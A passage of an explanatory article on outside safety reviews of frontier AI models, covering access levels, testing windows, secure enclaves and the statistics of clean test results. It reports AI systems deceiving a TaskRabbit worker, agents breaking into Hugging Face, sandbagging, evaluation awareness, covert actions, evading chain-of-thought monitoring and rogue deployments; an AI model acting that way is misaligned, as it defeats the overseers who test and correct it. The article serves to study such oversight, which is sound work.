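# Independent safety review of AI systems before release, when reviewers see only part of the evidence

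## What an outside safety review is and who carries it out

In an outside safety review, people who do not work for an AI company judge how dangerous its systems are, or whether the company has made a good case that they are safe. The developer is the company that builds the system, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The external reviewer is the person or organization that judges it. Reviewers concentrate on severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or acting on its own in ways its developer cannot stop. They give an opinion, sometimes publicly and sometimes privately. The opinion is not binding, so the developer can disagree and release the system anyway.

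Release usually means public release, when customers get the model, but a developer's own staff often start using it well before then to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The field usually calls this "internal deployment". Outside testing has mostly taken place shortly before public release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons to think that is too late. A model with aims its developer never intended could set up an unauthorised operation inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, before any customer uses it.

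When a developer releases a model to the public, it normally publishes a system card, which reports its tests of the model and the safeguards around it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that details of how the developer reached those results can be scant. A risk report is a newer and more ambitious document, in which the developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A risk report has to explain how the results support its conclusion, which a system card can leave readers to work out, so an outsider can look for faulty steps in the argument.

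Developers' safety rules rely heavily on capability thresholds. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, explains that a threshold is an ability that points to potentially severe risk, can be tested for, and should trigger particular safety measures once a model has it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure. The developer's own team first tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the team adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that comes out just under the threshold may never reach the second stage, so accurate measurement near the threshold is important. The Forum singles out such near misses as results that an outsider might usefully re-run.

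### Three kinds of review

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "third-party assessment" loosely, and the words cover at least three activities that need different evidence and support different conclusions.

In the most familiar kind of review, the reviewer tests the model by giving it questions or tasks and scoring the results. UK AISI uses four methods. Automated question sets are quick and cover many topics. Agent tests give the model software tools and a long task, often finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help in a more open-ended way. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with AI against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. The institute plans to start with the methods that need the fewest resources and move to more demanding ones if something looks worrying, so a first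 automated pass takes days and a full investigation can take several weeks.

Testing methods differ enormously in effort, which is easy to miss when a developer reports only that outsiders "tested" its model. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, roughly estimated that external red-teaming generally involves several experts probing a model for about ten hours each. By its estimate, a specialist team may have spent about 10,000 hours developing a standard suite of capability tests.

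In June 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It also let METR read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. METR (2026) ran its suite of software tasks and warned that the resulting measurement depended heavily on how it handled some of the results. Even a measurement without this problem would have covered only what the model can do. The likelihood of a disaster also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it and whether anyone is watching.

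Criticising the developer's own safety argument is more like refereeing a scientific paper. The reviewer reads the developer's written case and looks for missing evidence and for steps that do not follow. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonprofit METR agreed with Bowman and colleagues that the risk was low. But it thought their supporting claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks was too imprecise about which tasks it covered. When METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic argument, about the risk of AI automating research and development, it found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

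A reviewer can also start from its own question and assess risk independently. The clearest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). The evidence came from METR's own tests, public documents and non-public information that the companies supplied. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.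 The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI as a whole, and METR did not time it to any product launch.

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report, METR distinguished criticism from independent assessment. It said it had critiqued Anthropic's evidence and arguments, and had not built its own case for risk or safety, which might have started from different threats. Anthropic's report covered nine routes by which sabotage by a model might lead to catastrophe. By design, it left out other threats, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon, so a critic's favourable opinion of the report does not cover them. An independent assessor can choose which threats to examine, but still depends on the developer for most of the inside facts.

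Developers tend to divide the work differently. The Frontier Model Forum lists three kinds: confirmation (checking the developer's own tests and reasoning), robustness (examining its safety claims by other methods), and supplementation (lending it expertise or staff it lacks). Each starts from something the developer claims or needs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also starts there, defining third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Risk Report has no obvious place in either scheme. This seems to be a gap, because the dangers a developer has made no claim about are the ones an outsider is best placed to raise.

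### Internal teams, auditors and regulators

Large developers also employ people to challenge their safety cases. Anthropic published two reviews with its 2025 risk report, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Internal reviewers know the systems far better than any outsider, but they are paid by the company whose work they are judging. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside reviewers complement internal teams and cannot replace them. That is fair, but it leaves open what should happen when the two disagree.

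Financial auditors work to settled rules, and the law generally requires listed companies to have an auditor. AI safety review has no equivalent rules or requirement. The Forum concedes that frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, lack technical standards for capability testing, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. UK AISI thinks the science is too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Several reviewers have started to write their own rules. NPR describes a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest.

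An external reviewer also cannot block a release, as a medicines regulator can by refusing to license a drug. NPR found no law that makes third-party evaluation compulsory; the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers without requiring it. A government institute that tests models by agreement with developers is still an external reviewer in this sense. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it now hosts in its offices to the examiners whom regulators station inside big banks. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One large difference is that a bank examiner works for a body with legal power over the bank.

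### The main reviewers

Few organisations can do this work. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research studies scheming, which its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models' biological capabilities. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for how evaluators should operate.

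UK AISI, a government body, tests models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, for effects on society, for autonomous action and for the strength of their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The same organisations come up repeatedly. For example, when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, asked OpenAI who had tested its models before release, OpenAI listed the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a security firm, Pattern Labs.

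### From GPT-4 to the incidents of 2026

The practice began informally. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself, then tested whether it could make money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model was ineffective at this, though in one exercise it got a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC could not train the model further for the task (fine-tuning) and never had the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version. The same team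 tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. In December, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) reported in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that four simple agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The researchers warned that their tests were not adequate to rule out this ability in near-future systems.

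Special access then seems to have stopped. In 2024 AI Lab Watch complained that many people in AI safety believed METR had ongoing early access to new models, when it appeared to have had none since those first tests. The blog identified one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, Google DeepMind with UK AISI, but the model's safety training was in place and the evaluators could not fine-tune it. METR's *Featured Research* page is consistent with the complaint, as it lists no work between March 2023 and August 2024. From then until September 2026 it lists 18 entries that METR marks as partnerships with developers. Up to October 2025 these were all tests of models. Reviews of developers' methods and arguments came next, followed by the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI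 models and datasets. Similar admissions followed, and demand for reviewers rose sharply. In late September six large technology companies signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. By November Anthropic had given six METR staff access close to that of its own employees, and OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

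The value of an outside safety review depends on whether the reviewer's opinion is reliable given the evidence they could see, whether anyone else can check that opinion, and whether it changes what the developer does.

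## What reviewers are allowed to see

Outside reviewers need to use the model, know how the developer trained it and where it runs, ask staff questions, and have enough time for all this. Developers limit several of these at once, and plenty of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. A team with a month but no way to switch off a model's safeguards cannot find out what the model would do without them, and a team with full access but only three days may not have time to build the right test.

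### The model, the background information and the staff

Black-box access is the least a reviewer can usefully have. The reviewer sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets the reviewer see the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Grey-box access is anything in between, and might include permission to fine-tune the model on the reviewer's own data or to see the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that these probabilities save an evaluator from running the same question many times to get a reliable average score.

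Even black-box access varies in quality. Developers train their released models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A reviewer who sees only this protected product may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Reviewers can avoid this mistake more easily if they can turn off the filters and use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. The chain of thought also helps, because it can show whether a model failed at a task or declined to do it. Developers can share the raw text or only a summary, but a summary may omit relevant text, such as a statement that the model is probably being tested.

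Background information can change what a test result means. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing pictures from code. This is less impressive if you know that the model's training data may have contained many TikZ drawings of animals. Reviewers also need to know which version they are testing, since a developer could in principle submit one version and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

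A developer can give reviewers ample access to one kind of evidence and withhold another. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the investigation of the Hugging Face attack that METR published in August 2026. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had coordinated. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so readers had only the company's account of the cause. OpenAI disclosed, the day METR published, that complex cheating had become more common during one training run and was then reinforced.

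Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training as well. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposed three tiers of access in July 2026: testing unfinished versions of the model (checkpoints), reading the training data and the records of what the model did in training, and reviewing how staff responded to warning signs. Apollo expects that a tendency to scheme could appear midway through training and no longer be visible in the final version, the one everybody tests. Its own experiments so far support only part of this. In one scenario, a late checkpoint of an OpenAI model sided with whatever was grading it, against the developer's preferences, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Behaviour can therefore change a lot during training, but in this case it became easier to see.

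Reviewers may run better tests if they can talk to the developer's staff. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early test by ARC, in which the company wrote that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. But a reviewer who plans tests with the developer becomes less independent. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, get the most contact with staff.

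### Access levels and the EU's "appropriate"

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the main official text on reviewers' access. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drew it up. Developers that sign the Code commit to using outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

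The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define exactly what that includes. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an access level for each of these phrases.

**Access Level 1 (AL1)** combines black-box access with what Charnock and colleagues call minimal information, and matches "best practice". They consider it the least a signatory can offer. Before release, the reviewer can query the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the chain of thought, and turn filters on and off. The developer discloses the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), which topics it excluded from the training data, and which topics with both peaceful and harmful uses it kept. It also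 tells the reviewer whether its own tests produced conflicting results, and describes its safeguards and how well they perform. The reviewer gets at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.

**Access Level 2 (AL2)** matches "the state of the art" and adds grey-box access. The reviewer can fine-tune the model on any data, change how it picks its next word, and see both the probabilities behind its choices and the filters' scores for each input and output. The developer also explains its testing methods in detail and discloses non-public settings for the model's tools. Developers have provided most of this before in some form. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning on custom data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters along with documented weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues recommend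 AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and think leading developers could provide it now.

**Access Level 3 (AL3)** matches "more innovative" methods and gives white-box access. Reviewers can read and change the model's activations and see its gradients, which show how adjusting each weight would change the result. They can also test the filters separately and define what fine-tuning should reward. The developer provides a detailed breakdown of its training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act, and its rules on which employees can use the system. A review at this level requires more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for step changes in capability, or where the release decision depends on the results. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

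The researchers matched these levels to the Code based on their interpretation of it, and they accept that others could read the Code differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that the Code's idea of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators already includes activations and gradients where appropriate. On that reading, black-box access looks like a low minimum for outside evaluators.

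People don't yet use the labels consistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2. A developer that claimed to offer "AL1" could mean quite different things.

### How many days reviewers get

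Under the Code, 20 business days, about four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and methods. Most published testing windows are much shorter. miclchen collected the published windows from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. miclchen advises readers to check the original documents, so the figures below are provisional. Charnock and colleagues separately report a testing window of about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

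| Model and release date | Reviewer | Published window |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most work done in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | access began 7 days before launch |
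| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 had the longest window. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation. Some of the other reviews predate the Code, but reviewers had no more time in the later ones. Judged on time alone, most of these reviews would fall short of AL1, which is supposed to be the minimum. The list covers only models whose developers or reviewers published a duration, so it may not represent the industry. A window is the time the reviewer had the model, which can be longer than the time spent working on it.

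Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

Charnock and colleagues think that reviewers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that fail. But longer reviews tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the review and then release a version the reviewers didn't test.

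### The argument for looking inside the model

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the standard case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. (Casper is also one of Charnock's co-authors.) They point out that a model accepts a practically endless variety of inputs. Reviewers can try only a few, and their own assumptions influence which ones they choose. If someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, reviewers may never type it. Hurel and colleagues highlight another of the paper's arguments, that a reviewer who sees only inputs and outputs can easily misjudge what caused an answer.

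A reviewer with access to a model's internals can search automatically for dangerous inputs, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, and look for signs of deception in its activations. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer designed and trained the system. Later experiments lend some support to the argument for greater access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, for example, fine-tuning recovered abilities that models were deliberately hiding, which prompting could not do reliably.

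A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research thinks this ability, called evaluation awareness, has made the problem more urgent. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Reviewers need unusual access to measure this effect, since ordinary users cannot edit a model's reasoning.

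A model may also recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. When it suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. A reviewer who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this.

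Apollo concludes from this that external evaluators should have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants external evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it thinks they should have whatever access the internal evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

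Apollo's business is carrying out these evaluations, so it has an interest in how much access outside reviewers get. The evidence is also uneven. Editing the chain of thought falls well short of full white-box access, and the Mythos Preview figures are only as reliable as the tools Anthropic used to interpret the activations. Still, the demand for equal access is hard to dismiss. If a developer thinks it needs to look inside a model to test it properly, outside reviewers probably need to as well.

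### What developers and evaluators each want to hide

Developers are most afraid of losing the model's weights. Training a leading model is very expensive, and anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. The fear has some basis. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is the most relevant example in their report. Their other cases include a Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and OpenAI's complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models by querying them on a large scale. They acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical.

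Partial access carries risks too. The probabilities behind a model's word choices can reveal details of its architecture. A helpful-only version could assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Developers also have less admirable reasons to refuse. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret can protect a company from copyright claims, and Charnock and colleagues mention that worrying behaviour could damage a company's reputation if it became public. Evaluators have little power to object, because the arrangements are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can withdraw.

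Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, but most of them test a model through an interface that the developer runs, which exposes every question to the developer. If those questions end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose, the model can do well on the test without being any safer. For example, it might learn to refuse those exact requests and still answer similar ones. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study that they read as finding strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models examined. In fields like cybersecurity, the questions themselves may also contain dangerous information.

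Even knowing the method can help a developer do well on a test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised official test conditions and changed how the car behaved. AI developers would not need such software, because they usually know when someone is testing their models. Some developers promise not to keep records of what customers send, but it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that it is kept.

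Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. P<sub>M</sub> is the information the model's owner wants to hide, and R<sub>E</sub> is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. Likewise, P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> overlaps with R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> overlaps with R<sub>M</sub>. Activations are an obvious example of the first overlap. The second is less direct. The owner wants to check that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, but watching the evaluator work reveals the test questions.

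### Testing inside a secure enclave

Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms can reduce the risk to a developer. An interface can also do this by letting reviewers use some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. None of these measures stops the developer from seeing the test questions.

Confidential computing is meant to protect both sides. The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties can come to trust one:

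1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check those signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded and signs it with the key.
3. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If the software is public, anyone can rebuild it and confirm that the fingerprints match.
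4. Only then do the developer and the evaluator send in the encrypted weights and questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the results they agreed on, and shuts down.

This reduces the need for trust without removing it. A cloud provider and a chip manufacturer that worked together could still break the protection.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working prototype of this kind and ran three safety benchmarks on it (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). It produced a signed record linking the model, the question and the answer, so others could check which model was tested. However, the enclave used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that normally run AI models. They report that this cost 21.7 times as much and was about 100 times slower. Enclaves on newer graphics chips have largely solved that problem. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, although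 they take the figure from earlier measurements of the chip.

Each side also brings secret code, which creates a harder problem. The evaluator has to be sure that the developer's hidden code will not copy out the questions, and the developer has to be sure that the evaluator's hidden code will not copy out the weights. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only an approved list of basic mathematical operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both parties must approve the code before it runs.

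The first test of double-blind evaluation on confidential material took place in the summer of 2026. AVERI ran unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions about harmful content on the same model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and UK AISI, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

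MINT Research describes how the pilot fell short of the full design. Google did not have enough engineering time to rewrite all of its code using approved operations, so some of it remained hidden and outside the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on what software was running, and outsiders could not fully rebuild part of that software. Since Google supplied both the model and the cloud, AVERI still had to place some trust in the company it was testing. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

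The evaluators in the pilot also had only black-box access. They sent questions and read answers in private, which protects the integrity of a test but does not let anyone check whether the model recognizes that it is being tested without saying so. Deeper testing in an enclave is at an earlier stage. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, has worked with the think tank Pour Demain on a design for grey-box tests, in which the weights never leave the enclave and the auditor receives only the agreed results.

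*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would let reviewers measure a model's internal computations without seeing the weights. A separate control would limit how much information could leave, so that reviewers could not reconstruct the model from many small measurements. The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but the measuring interface, which reviewers would need for white-box work, is still only a design and has yet to be built and tested.

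## What partial evidence can and cannot show

A reviewer who watches a model break into a computer network has proved that the model can do it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. The model might succeed with better tools, a clearer instruction or more attempts, or it might have held back on purpose. This difference matters in nearly every outside review, because reviewers mostly report that they looked for something and did not find it.

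A single failure is proof of a hazard only if the reviewer saw the dangerous act itself. Many tests measure indirect signs, such as an activation pattern that often accompanies deception, and these can appear in a harmless model. Even a real failure may depend on an artificial set-up. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the settings in which they were obtained. An observed failure therefore proves that the hazard exists under the test conditions, but doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

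### How much a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the hazard was before the test, how often the test catches the hazard when it is there (its sensitivity), and how often it wrongly flags a harmless model (its false-alarm rate). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines them. If the prior chance is p, the sensitivity is s and the false-alarm rate is f, then:

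chance of a hazard after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hazard, so a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. The test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless models, so 855 of them pass. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, the other 50 also pass. Of the 905 models that pass, 50 are then dangerous, or 5.5%. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, only 10 of them pass, and the share falls to 1.2%.

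| Share of hazards the test catches | Chance of a hazard after a clean result | Chance of a hazard after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

The test in the top row is worthless because it flags dangerous and harmless models equally often. But someone who reads only that a model passed can't tell whether it passed this test or the one in the bottom row.

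The last column shows that an alarm isn't proof either. Even when a test catches 99% of hazards, almost one in three alarms is false, because harmless models far outnumber hazardous ones. The reviewer can usually investigate an alarm by reading the transcript, running the test again or asking the developer for an explanation. But after a clean result there is no particular transcript to go back to, and a rushed reviewer will normally move on.

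A reader's estimate of the risk after a clean result also depends on their estimate before it. If a test catches half of hazards, someone who thought a hazard was 30% likely would still think it 18% likely after a clean result, while someone who began at 2% would be at about 1%. A worried outsider and a confident developer can therefore read the same report, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

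More tests help if they miss hazards for different reasons. A second test that also catches half of hazards, independently of the first, would bring the 5.5% down to 3%. If both tests miss the same hazards, the second clean result adds almost nothing. This is common in AI testing, where a single cause, such as a model behaving well whenever it detects a test, can make a whole set of results unreliable.

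Usually nobody knows a test's sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer thinks a test is equally likely to catch 90% of hazards or only 5%. A clean result then leaves a 5.8% risk, about five times the risk left by a test known to catch 90%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the test is bad, so reviewers may learn more by checking the test than by running it again.

### What 300 clean trials leave open

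Reviewers also want to know how often a model misbehaves. If it fails in a fraction r of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when r is about 1%. A reviewer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials.

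A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't distinguish between these possibilities. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, there is a 97% chance that 300 trials will show no failures, and a million uses would still produce about 100. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

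That is feasible for short questions with automatic scoring, but much less so for long tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports costs for a simulated company network, which UK AISI built as its hardest hacking test. The institute ran the test 12 times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million about $500 million. Reviewers who test through a developer's ordinary public service may also hit its limits on how many requests a customer can send, which Charnock and colleagues say can prevent statistically significant results.

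The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300. An attacker also chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random, and someone who knows the trigger for a backdoor can make the model fail every time.

### Why nobody knows how sensitive the tests are

A medical researcher can measure a test's sensitivity by trying it on patients whose illness another method has already confirmed. AI reviewers have no comparable set of frontier models known to be dangerous, so they have to guess how much their tests miss. There are good reasons to think it could be a lot.

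One is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, and it takes time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra before its release, narrowed its assessment to fit, and ended up with four days. After a release, thousands of people have months to find better prompts and build better tools around the model. The reviewer is trying to estimate what all of them could eventually get it to do.

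Reading the model's reasoning solves only part of this problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to check GPT-5's reasoning during its pre-release evaluation. The check helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. But a model that is trying to do well can still do badly because the tester gave it poor tools, and its reasoning may not reveal the problem.

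Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because more effort on the same kind of test may not help. A model that recognises a test can't fake an ability it lacks, so a reviewer can still trust a demonstrated success. But it can hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness therefore casts the most doubt on behavioural tests that find no problems.

In the sampling example, suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 30 of the 300 clean trials then show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The bound on its failure rate in those conditions rises from 1% to about 10%, and the reviewer cannot tell which 30 trials were useful.

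The limited evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested weakens tests without making them useless. In Apollo Research's experiment with o3, the model took covert actions often enough to notice even before the researchers removed its remarks about being tested. The problem may be worse in newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. thezvi expects future Astra models always to know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. OpenAI's finding doesn't establish that, but Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, is almost as pessimistic. In a statement quoted by NPR, he wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe nobody is watching.

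The version a reviewer tests may also differ from the one customers get, as it did with GPT-4. Suppose a very good test has lowered the estimated chance of a hazard to 1.2%, and the developer then trains the model a little more. If that extra training has a 3% chance of introducing the hazard, the released model has about a 4% chance of having it. No amount of further testing on the old version could bring that figure below 3%.

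Tests can also overstate the risk from a released model. Engadget notes that the OpenAI models UK AISI tested lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that public versions have, so an ordinary customer could probably get less from the public versions than the results suggest. Measuring the danger to the public also requires testing the guardrails on the version the developer releases.

### Random gaps and chosen gaps

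Reviewers who see only part of the evidence need to know who chose that part. For example, a developer might have 100 records of test runs, five of which show the model sabotaging its task. An outside reviewer could read 50 of the records and find nothing wrong.

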